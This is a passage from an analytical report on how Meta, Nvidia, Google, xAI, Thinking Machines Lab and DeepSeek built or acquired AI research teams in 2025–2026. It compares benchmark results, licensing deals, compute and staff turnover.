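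*Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta's own comparison with competing models was more mixed than its announcement. Wonder Full completed 13.1% of the tasks in a test of legal work, against 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the closest competitor. It scored 57.5% on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.3%. But Opus 5.5 scored 70.5% to Wonder Full's 59% on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a whole program from scratch, and also did better on health questions and on operating a computer. Meta warned that it might not have found the best settings for the other companies' models, and that the SWE-Marathon figures were not a controlled comparison.

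Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, which gives 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the first five places, and Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50. Wonder Full therefore scored at most 50, at least eight points behind the leader. It came first on one of the nine tests, which involves reading long PDFs.

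The model had not changed, so the new tests must have suited it less well. Meta may have trained it heavily on the kinds of tasks in the older index, or Wonder Full may have been weaker at science and coding, which now make up half of the score. Meta tried to address the first possibility in advance. *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3 would have done had it matched Wonder Full on familiar ones. This compares Wonder Full only with Meta's previous model, so competitors' models may generalize even better.

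### The November releases

Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59.

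Muse Wonder scored 44 on the same index, and Wonder Full was at least 15 points behind Fable 5.2. Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 62 at its strongest setting in September but was down to 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*.

Meta was more competitive on price. Its small model Muse Ember scored 36 points, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Only Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had models that offered the best score available at some level of cost.

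Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models than the ones they sell. A company can use such a model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next one, long before outsiders can test the model. Meta has unreleased models too, but outsiders don't know how they compare. Two companies may offer equally good models to the public while one of them is months ahead.

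In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a first tier of frontier developers and Google and xAI in a second, and asks where Meta belongs. In October he judged that on traditional benchmarks the Wonder models were behind only Opus 5.5 and similar to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. But Google is in his second tier despite Argon's similarity to Astra, so one strong set of scores is evidently not enough for the first. The November results suggest that Meta, which had released a frontier model but was not yet a contender, also belonged in the second tier.

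Lambert was more impressed by what Meta had done for open-weight models. A few days after Muse Wonder, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. He called it the strongest American open model by quite some margin, though still behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training.

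The license for Muse Spark Open requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement with Meta before deploying the model, and anyone who puts it in a product must display the words "Built with Muse". Meta had released a much smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, in August under the Apache 2.0 license, which places almost no limits on commercial use, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

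### Better methods or more compute

Meta hired new researchers, rebuilt its training software, reorganized the staff and bought far more computing power, all at the same time. Meta's claim about Muse Spark's efficiency is the most useful evidence for separating the effects of these changes.

Meta said it could match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the training compute. To measure the saving, it trained a series of small models with its new methods and fitted a scaling law, a curve that predicts a model's performance from its training compute. It then compared how much compute the old and new methods needed to reach the same performance. If the saving holds for large models, using as much compute as Maverick with the new methods would be equivalent to using more than ten times as much with the old ones.

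Meta has not published how much compute it used to train Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* also lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed. Better methods made training at least ten times as compute-efficient, but that doesn't show how much compute Meta used. A larger compute budget may have multiplied the gain by some unknown amount, so Muse Spark may have used less compute than Maverick or much more.

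The comparison also covers only pretraining, and Maverick was an easy model to beat. Meta says Muse Spark was also much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison. Those probably did not include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish little about their training methods.

Even so, a tenfold improvement in nine months is strong evidence that Meta had lacked know-how. The company had plenty of chips when it trained Llama 4, but the model was disappointing. A Meta executive told Big Technology that the company was behind on reasoning and mixture-of-experts designs because it had not done the exploratory research that other labs had. Most of the recruits in Zuckerberg's founding memo had worked on reasoning models, so they knew what Meta was missing.

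### What the reorganization contributed

Zuckerberg blames the way he organized the Llama 4 team. 龙 reports in *扎克伯格谈Muse* that he said he had built it like the teams behind Instagram's recommendations and Meta's advertising, with hundreds of people or even more than a thousand working in parallel. He now thinks training a language model takes a small group that works closely together. According to Huxiu, Wang kept the structure very flat, with more than 200 researchers reporting directly to him, and compared research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds make up most of the value.

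The explanation is more believable because Zuckerberg was admitting his own mistake, but it also flatters the people now in charge. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes early research problems, internal politics and criticism of Wang's lack of experience during the rebuilding. Meta also set up a separate unit to supply data for improving the models. Fortune (2026) reports that many people saw it as a way for Zuckerberg to hedge his bet on Wang.

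Meta brought in the new researchers and the new structure together, so it's impossible to tell from its results how much each contributed. As a rough comparison, Microsoft and Amazon each produced their first strong model about eleven months after giving one team the job, and Meta took nine. These times are close even though Meta recruited far more aggressively, which suggests that a large company needs most of a year to set up its software, prepare data and train a model, whoever it hires. Meta's recruits may have made more difference to the model's quality than to its speed of development. Muse Spark ranked fourth in the world, while Amazon's Ergo was well behind the best closed models.

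Ruoming Pang left before Meta released Muse Spark, and Jiahui Yu left before Muse Wonder. Meta kept improving its models without them, so by then much of what they knew must have been in its code or known to others at the company.

### Where the money mattered

Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, about double the $72 billion it spent in 2025. Hardly any of the 2026 spending can have helped Muse Spark, which came out in the second week of April, because data centers take a long time to build and Meta had to finish training the model before releasing it. Muse Spark must have depended mainly on chips that Meta had bought earlier.

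Compute probably mattered more for Muse Wonder. Meta trained it at Prometheus, a data center that can draw about a gigawatt of power. In its announcement, the company credited larger and stronger base models for Wonder Full's better results on unfamiliar tasks. The same team had first found more efficient methods and then applied them at a larger scale, which made both the methods and the added compute more valuable.

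Zuckerberg had to decide on much of this spending before he knew whether the new team would succeed. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before he had seen the models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". If Meta had waited for Muse Spark's results before buying the chips, it would have needed longer to train a much larger model.

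The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in July that a frontier model requires data, talent and compute. It said Meta was the only hyperscaler (an operator of very large data centers) or new AI lab on track to be world class in all three, and thought Meta might well be ahead of Google within six months. Wonder Full scored three points higher than Gemini 4 Argon in October, but two weeks later Argon was at least level with it on the revised index.

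Other developers were also catching up. By July 17, six laboratories had a model above 50 points on the index, up from two in early June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). One was the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 scored 57 when Meta's best model had 51. Some of Meta's progress may therefore have come from published research and other advances available to everyone.

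### Meta's head start

Meta started from a much stronger position than most companies trying to catch up. It had trained several generations of Llama models and owned enough chips to start experiments immediately. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang was overseeing thousands of engineers and scientists by August 2025, so the recruits did not have to build an organization from nothing. Zuckerberg said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that Meta's huge collection of images and video was very helpful for training models to understand them. Meta's advertising business could pay for the work for years before the models earned anything.

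A company trying to catch up with the same methods would probably need more than 469 days if it also had to raise money, build a data center and hire its first engineers. Meta's experience shows how quickly a new research team can improve a company that already has nearly everything else. It is weaker evidence of what such a team could do alone, because the recruits had Meta's chips, data and staff.

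## Nvidia, Groq and Poolside, licensing the tools as well as hiring the staff

Nvidia dominates the market for chips used to train AI models, so it is unlikely to run out of them the way a startup can. Between September 2025 and August 2026 it made three license-and-hire deals. The first two were for chip technology, and the third, with Poolside, was for a complete system for building language models. Observers suspected that the licenses in the Inflection and Adept deals were mainly a way to pay investors. Poolside's software was much more important to its deal, so the deal is a good test of whether a company can buy organizational knowledge in the form of code.

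### Two deals for chip designs

In September 2025 Nvidia spent more than $900 million in cash and stock to license technology from the chip startup Enfabrica and hire its chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and other employees, according to *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia* (Shibu, 2025). Nvidia had been an investor in the company since 2023.

The second deal, on December 24, was with Groq and was reportedly worth $20 billion. Groq designs chips for inference (running a trained model), where Nvidia has more competition than in training. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* explains that Groq's chips hold data in on-chip memory, so they don't need the separate high-bandwidth memory that was in short supply. The chips produce answers quickly but can't serve very large models efficiently. Investors had valued the whole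 company at $6.9 billion that September, so the reported price for a license and some of the staff was almost three times that.

Groq announced that the license was non-exclusive and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other employees would join Nvidia to develop the technology further. Ross became chief software architect, according to w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026). 杨 writes in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* that most of the staff reportedly went with him and that some US lawmakers complained that such deals sidestep merger review. Nvidia wanted the people who had made the chip design even though such designs are among the most thoroughly documented kinds of technical knowledge.

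Groq kept its cloud service running under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards. TNW reported that by August 2026 Groq had raised money from investors including Nvidia at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its valuation before the deal. Groq still owned its designs, so investors probably thought much of the company's value had left with the staff. They may also have worried that Groq would have to compete with Nvidia, which could now use the same technology.

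### The terms of the Poolside deal

Poolside set out the terms of its deal with Nvidia in a letter to investors in August 2026. Nvidia would pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to the Model Factory, Poolside's name for its model-building software, and offer jobs to 109 employees. Nvidia would also invest $1 billion in the remaining company at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which works out to a stake of just under 8%. Poolside planned to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027. It told them the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire".

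The 109 offers covered nearly everyone who built the models. Poolside had only about a hundred researchers and engineers in July, according to figures co-founder Eiso Kant gave Latent Space. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* reports that the offers went to people who had worked on Laguna, Poolside's family of models. Some of those people may have declined.

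The founders stayed at Poolside, where Kant, Jason Warner and Margarida Garcia planned to continue doing research. At Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Windsurf and Groq, by contrast, the buyer had hired the leaders first. Nvidia would probably have insisted on getting Kant if it had thought that a few exceptional people held most of the know-how, though the founders may have refused to go. Kant had said in July that he would rather live in a world with a hundred model companies than one with five, even if Poolside were one of the five.

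The $12 billion valuation is harder to explain. Poolside kept its founders, models and software, and can license the software to other companies too, as Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* points out. Groq had also kept its technology but had lost its founder and president when investors valued it at only $3.5 billion. Nvidia agreed to Poolside's valuation as part of a much larger deal, so independent investors might not have agreed to the same figure.

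*엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026) reports that Nvidia wanted the new staff for Nemotron, its own family of open-weight models. Nvidia had formed a coalition in March with Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and Perplexity to share data, expertise and computing for open models. 권 sees the Poolside deal as a response to the growing influence of Chinese open models. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support open models, because it sells more chips if many companies run AI than if a few large developers control it. Some of those developers, including Google, also design their own chips.

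### What the Model Factory contains

Kant said Poolside tried to minimize the time it took to turn a researcher's idea into a result the team could trust, and then to use that result in the next model. The software therefore covers every stage of model building. The table draws mainly on Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the system.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
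| Data pipelines | Clean, filter and rank web pages, code and other text, at about 20 trillion tokens a day |
| Hive | Has language models write and check synthetic text, of which it has produced about 4.4 trillion tokens |
| AutoMixer | Works out how much of each kind of data to use |
| Blender | Mixes the data and streams it to the chips during training |
| Titan | Trains the model, from pretraining through reinforcement learning |
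| Scheduler | Assigns jobs to a cluster of around 10,000 chips, usually in under a minute |
| Experiment tracking | Records the code, data and results of every run |

To test whether more synthetic code in the training data would make a model better at programming, a researcher changes a setting in a configuration file and submits the job. The scheduler finds free chips, Blender streams the new data mixture, Titan trains a small model on it, and the system tests the result automatically. If the change helps, the team can apply it to the next large model by changing another setting. Air Street Press' *Poolside’s Laguna S 2.1* reports that one researcher tried 500 variations on a model's architecture over a weekend.

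Experiment tracking comes closest to an organization's memory. Poolside can trace a token in its training data back to the original document, and any version of a model back to the run that produced it. Kant said he could still repeat experiments from two years earlier. Newcomers and AI agents can look up what the team has already tried instead of asking someone who remembers. Poolside's researchers were already using agents to write code, launch jobs and analyze results.

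The software also preserves fixes that took a long time to find. Poolside's training run for Laguna M.1, its first large model in the series, became unstable. Poolside traced the problem to one step in which the chips added up gradients, which determine how a model's parameters should change. The chips did this sum in 16-bit precision, and as the numbers inside the model grew, the rounding errors became large enough to disrupt the rest of training. Poolside switched that sum to 32-bit precision.

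The team also found that about 5% of the tokens in M.1's training were blank padding. M.1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and it sent all the padding in a batch to the same expert, or specialized part of the network, which could overload that expert. Poolside added fixes for these problems to the code before it trained the next model, Laguna XS.2, which had no stability problems. Anyone who licenses the code gets the fixes even without understanding them, but an engineer who doesn't know why a setting is there may undo it when adapting the code to new chips.

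### What Poolside built with it

Poolside trained and released XS.2 in five weeks, which it credits to the Model Factory. Some of that speed came from the model's smaller size. XS.2 uses 3 billion parameters for each token and M.1 uses 23.4 billion, so XS.2 needed about an eighth of the training compute for a similar amount of data. Poolside used a third as many chips for XS.2, so pretraining should have taken less than 40% as long as it did for M.1, even if the team had learned nothing from the earlier model.

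Poolside's next release, XS 2.1, is better evidence that the company was learning. It came out on July 2, 2026, nine weeks after M.1 and XS.2, and matched M.1 on a test of programming in several languages with about one-seventh of the active parameters. Poolside released its best model, Laguna S 2.1, on July 21, 60 days after it began pretraining the model on 4,096 Nvidia H200 chips. According to Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), S 2.1 and XS 2.1 used exactly the same pretraining data, and most of the difference between S 2.1 and the smaller models came from better post-training.

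The table compares S 2.1 with other models as of July 2026. Both tests measure how well a model carries out programming and other computer tasks as an agent, and the second is harder.

| Model | Total parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | undisclosed | 88.8 | 73.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 88.3 | 69.0 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion | 70.2 | 40.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 56.4 | – |
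| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 38.6 | – |

S 2.1 was well short of the frontier, especially on DeepSWE, but very good for its size. It scored far higher than Nvidia's model of the same size and beat a model more than four times as large. Poolside ran S 2.1 in its own software and used the best published scores for the other models. It published a complete record of every final test run, so outsiders can check how the model got its answers.

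The comparison with Nemotron suggests why Nvidia was interested. Poolside, with about a hundred researchers and engineers, had built a better coding agent than the world's leading maker of AI chips, so a lack of chips can't explain Nvidia's weaker result. However, Poolside had concentrated on coding, while Nvidia may have had other priorities for Nemotron. Nvidia was also ahead in some methods, such as training in 4-bit precision, which makes better use of chips. Kant praised this work, which Poolside had not yet adopted.

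### Selling know-how as software

Poolside had already published much of what it knew. Its technical report explains many of the methods, and anyone can download the XS.2 model. Titan started from TorchTitan, an open-source training library, to which Poolside made more than 2,200 changes. A competitor could start from the same library and read about some of those changes, but would have to write and test its own, whereas Nvidia got the finished code through its license.

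Data is harder to copy from a publication. In *Poolside's Model Factory*, Brandizzi praises the engineering and thinks other European laboratories should imitate it. He points out that the report gives little detail about the data, though he doesn't blame Poolside for this. Someone with only the report would therefore lack an important part of the system.

Nvidia evidently didn't think the software was enough by itself, since it tried to hire nearly everyone who used it. That fits Kant's comparison with Foxconn, in which someone who had seen the factory grow could rebuild it but a visitor could not. But Nvidia may have made the offers for other reasons, such as to add experienced researchers, whatever software they used, or to keep them away from competitors.

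Nvidia sought both the code and the staff, so its results can't show how much each was worth. Poolside may provide a better test, because it has the same software and its founders but will have to replace most of the people who accept Nvidia's offers. If it can get back to releasing a competitive model every two months with new staff, most of the know-how must be in the software and a few long-serving people. A company that licensed the Model Factory without hiring anyone from Poolside would be an even better test of the software alone.

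The most useful thing to measure at Nvidia is how quickly the Poolside team trains and releases models. A better Nemotron model wouldn't prove much, because Nemotron would probably have improved without the team. At Poolside, the team took about two months to train and release a model, and it should be able to do the same at Nvidia if the know-how moved with the people and their tools. If it takes much longer, some of that know-how probably depended on Poolside's clusters, data or ways of working. Nvidia's greater supply of chips should help, but the team will also have to fit its software into a much larger organization with its own methods.

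The deal also helps show how chips and know-how depend on each other. When Poolside announced an agreement to rent chips from CoreWeave in October 2025, Kant said the company could now demonstrate its advantages in research, engineering and data (CoreWeave, 2025). Poolside then failed to raise the $2 billion it needed for its planned cluster. Nvidia later paid three times that amount for the license alone. Poolside's methods were probably worth more to Nvidia than to Poolside, because Nvidia could afford to use them on a much larger scale.

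### Google's talks with Mechanize

In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion with the startup Mechanize, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Google would take a non-exclusive license to Mechanize's technology and hire some of its experts in developing and evaluating models.

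Mechanize makes training environments, which are simulated settings where AI agents practice during reinforcement learning. It also makes the systems that grade their work. In a coding environment, for example, an agent might have to repair a faulty program. The company's chief executive, Tamay Besiroglu, previously co-founded Epoch AI. SiliconANGLE reports that Mechanize had raised $9.1 million earlier in the year, a tiny fraction of the sum Google was discussing.

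Environments should be easier to transfer than a whole model factory, because a developer can connect them to its existing training software. Developers can also buy them without hiring anyone. Poolside trained S 2.1 with about 409,000 environments, some bought from outside suppliers. But a model learns little from a task it can already do reliably, so a developer needs a steady supply of harder ones. Google therefore has a reason to want the people who design environments as well as the existing collection.

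Kant was less sure that adding environments would keep working. He told Latent Space that they were one of the industry's "drugs", useful but overused, and that developers still had much more to learn from ordinary web data. Google had a more immediate need, because its models were still behind in coding. Gemini 4 Argon largely closed that gap, but it appeared only eight weeks after the talks were reported. Unless Google was already using Mechanize's environments, even a deal signed the week of the report would have come too late to contribute much to the model.

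## xAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek, teams built without a large deal

Most of the purchased teams joined companies that already had chips, data and training software, so it is hard to separate the recruits' contributions from the effect of those resources. Three companies that hired their first researchers without a large deal are useful comparisons because each began with different resources. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, had experienced researchers and soon had one of the world's largest computing clusters. Thinking Machines Lab had equally experienced researchers but much less computing power. DeepSeek, in China, had few people from leading Western laboratories and trained its best-known models on relatively few chips.

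### From xAI's founding to Grok 4

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, about four months after registering the company. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) describes his eleven co-founders, most of whom came from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft or OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, had worked at DeepMind. Jimmy Ba had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a widely used optimizer, and that paper has more than 95,000 citations. Manuel Kroiss led pretraining and Tony Wu led work on reasoning.

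| Step | Date | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | 4 |
| Colossus begins training models | July 2024 | 12 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24 |

xAI developed Grok 1 in four months, which was very quick for a first model, but it was well behind GPT-4 even in xAI's own tests. The company relied largely on rented chips until it built Colossus, a data center in Memphis. Glitchwire reports that construction took 122 days and that xAI later doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips.

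Grok 3 was competitive with the best models when it came out, seven months after Colossus began operating, and Grok 4 was at or near the top of most public rankings. xAI therefore took 19 months to reach the frontier if Grok 3 counts, or 24 if only Grok 4 does. Meta took a little over 15 months, but it already had chips and thousands of engineers when it began recruiting.

The dates suggest that the cluster helped a great deal. It doesn't explain all of xAI's progress, because Grok 2 had already come fairly close to the frontier on rented chips, and by early 2025 the team had been training models together for a year and a half.

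### The founders leave

Most of the founders were still at xAI when it released Grok 4. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that half of the founding team had left by February 11, 2026. Wu had announced his departure the day before, and Ba resigned within 24 hours of him, reportedly amid tensions over demands for better models. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-March that two more co-founders had left the previous week, after about a dozen senior engineers. The last two, Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, had reportedly left by March 28, and none of the eleven had stayed for three years.

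SpaceX bought xAI on February 2 in an all-stock merger that valued the AI company at $250 billion. In March Musk admitted that xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

The losses went well beyond the founders. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok left after the merger, and that Meta and Thinking Machines hired some of them. xAI also sued some former employees over what they had allegedly taken with them. The count of 50 includes people the company laid off or fired, so it doesn't show how many wanted to leave.

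The Next Web argued convincingly that xAI's main problems were organizational, since the company had plenty of money and chips. It also concluded that no amount of capital could rebuild a research culture after its creators had left, but that soon looked too pessimistic.

### Grok returns to the frontier and slips again

xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, 2026, four and a half months after the last founders reportedly left. The company had by then renamed itself SpaceXAI. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the model 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62. Grok 4.3, an earlier release, had scored 23 points less.

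Grok 4.6 was also more efficient than Opus 5 on a test of long office projects. It needed about 53 turns per task, while Opus 5 needed about 103 and read four times as many tokens. However, Opus 5 did the work better.

This recovery resembles Google's after it lost three of Gemini's four leaders, and is further evidence that a company can build a frontier model without the people who built its earlier ones. But Grok 4.6 may still draw on some of the founders' work. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that one of the main improvements was longer training of the previous model, Grok 4.5, with a new AI-generated dataset to improve its reasoning. xAI had released Grok 4.5 only a month earlier. Kroiss ran pretraining until March, so he may have worked on the models from which both versions developed.

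xAI had also stopped being a clear example of a team built without a large deal. Grok 4.5 was the first model it trained with the coding company Cursor, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, and SpaceX finished buying the company in August. Cursor's staff and its experience of how programmers use AI may explain part of Grok's improvement, especially as the model was strongest at agentic work.

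Grok did not keep up for long. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported that in September Musk rated Grok 4.7 about equal to Opus 5 but not to its successor, Opus 5.1. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, every version of Grok was at least eight points behind Opus 5.5, as was every other model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI.

新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that on November 10 Musk said the next version, Grok 4.8, was not as good as Opus 5.5 either. He expected Grok 5 to be better and thought it might take another two or three months. He had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but in early December it was still not out and Grok 4.8 was in beta. xAI has reached the frontier at least twice, but it has not released frontier models steadily enough to count as a contender.

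### Spare chips and new software

A chip shortage probably didn't cause these delays, because SpaceX rents chips to other AI developers. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, the original cluster, which had more than 220,000 chips. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), xAI would continue to work on a second cluster, Colossus 2.

Colossus 1 may have been of limited use for training by then. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the supercomputer's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training Grok. Chips in a large training run usually have to finish each step together, so the slower ones hold up the rest. The work of running a finished model for customers is easier to divide among different chips.

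That explanation doesn't cover Colossus 2, which has newer and more uniform chips. Saleem, in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs*, reports that SpaceX arranged to rent part of Colossus 2 to the startup Reflection from July for $150 million a month. Anthropic also uses Colossus 2, according to 新智元, which cites a SpaceX filing with US regulators. Either SpaceX had more computing power than xAI's researchers could use well, or it preferred the rent to faster progress on Grok.

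Musk blamed software for part of the delay. xAI replaced JAX and SGLang, two open-source tools for training and running models, with its own systems in C and C++, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The rewrite took about six to eight months, with help from engineers who had written software for SpaceX's Starship rockets and Starlink satellites.

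Rewriting the software may make later models faster to train. But engineers may leave out old fixes like the ones in Poolside's code, and many of the people who knew what those fixes were for had left xAI.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and other competitors. They included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Barret Zoph, who had run its post-training research. Several had worked on ChatGPT, so the group had more recent experience building a leading chatbot than xAI's founders had in 2023.

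In July 2025 Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That is an enormous first round for a startup, but it buys little computing power by frontier developers' standards. Poolside needed to raise the same amount to secure a cluster of 40,000 chips. At the rate Reflection agreed to pay for its part of Colossus 2, $2 billion would cover just over 13 months of computing, with nothing left for salaries.

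Competitors hired away three of Thinking Machines' co-founders within a year of its launch, before it had released a model of its own. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Murati and Schulman stayed, and the company had about 100 employees in 2026.

Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker lets customers fine-tune other developers' open-weight models. It gave the company something to sell and some practice in running training jobs reliably, but it must also have taken time away from building a model. In March 2026 Nvidia invested in the company and signed a multi-year agreement for one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips. The agreement may matter a great deal for future models, but it came too late to supply much of the computing for the first one.

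Thinking Machines released its model Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters with 41 billion active at a time, on July 15, 2026. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports that the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, and that the documentation contains almost nothing of interest about where the data came from. The team, which included former OpenAI researchers, drew on the work of two Chinese laboratories. It based Inkling's architecture on DeepSeek-V3 and used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the synthetic data for post-training.

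Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave Inkling 41 points on its index. Inkling was the best American open-weight model, but it was about 19 points behind Claude Fable 5 and 16 behind Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a day later. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)* later gave it 25 points, probably on a harder version of the index, where similar open-weight models had a median of 19.

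Inkling led American open-weight models for only three months. By mid-October, Meta's Muse Spark Open was ahead. Lambert wrote that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

Thinking Machines did better with smaller models. At the end of July it released Inkling Small, which has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it tied with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model of almost exactly the same size, and no open-weight model that small or smaller scored higher. The company could evidently make good use of limited compute, but it could not yet match the models of companies with much more.

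### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek also began in July 2023. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that already employed engineers to run its own AI clusters, so the new company could start with the fund's machines and staff.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, traced the people behind DeepSeek's models. They used OpenAlex, a public catalog of research publications, to look up the 223 researchers credited on five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and early 2025.

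| Group of authors | Number |
|---|---|
| Named on at least one of the five papers | 223 |
| Traced in OpenAlex | 211 |
| Traced, with known affiliations | 201 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions throughout their careers | 111 |
| Affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point | 197 |
| Affiliated with a US institution at some point | 49 |

As far as the catalog shows, more than half of the authors with known affiliations had studied and worked only in China. Of the 49 with experience in the US, 31 had spent just one year there. The study's list of their US institutions includes Google once, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

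The study's list of institutions includes a children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and several drug companies, which are unlikely employers for people who train language models. OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with other researchers of the same name, a common problem with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. Such errors would exaggerate the authors' foreign experience. But OpenAlex can also miss a degree or job abroad that produced no publication, so the true share who never left China could be higher or lower than the study's 55%.

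DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 people, but not all of them were researchers. It puts 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance.

Zegart and Johnston dispute the popular idea that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced young people. They compare citation counts for DeepSeek's authors and the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's average was much higher, at 4,403 citations to DeepSeek's 1,059, because of a few very famous researchers. The medians were closer, at 338 for OpenAI and 249 for DeepSeek. Citation counts are a poor measure of who can train a model, but DeepSeek's team clearly had research experience.

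The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026 to include two more papers, on V3.2 and V4. The pool of authors grew to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations had worked only in China, almost the same share as before.

In the original study, 31 people had contributed to all five papers, and in the update, 31 had contributed to all seven. Anyone on all seven papers is also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people if both studies counted authors the same way. If so, DeepSeek may have kept its entire core group from January 2024 to April 2026, the period in which xAI lost all of its founders. But a paper can credit someone who has already left, so some of the 31 may have left.

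### How DeepSeek caught up with so little compute

DeepSeek relied heavily on published work at first. Its first large models, in January 2024, came in two sizes already common among open-weight models and largely followed the design of Meta's Llama. Earlier papers disagreed about scaling laws, so the team ran its own experiments on how to divide compute between model size and training data. The larger of the two models, with 67 billion parameters, beat Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

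The team then began making its own improvements. While a language model generates text, it stores information about every earlier token in a key-value cache, which takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, compresses this cache, making it 93.3% smaller than that of the 67-billion-parameter model. V2 also uses a mixture-of-experts design, and training it cost 42.5% less.

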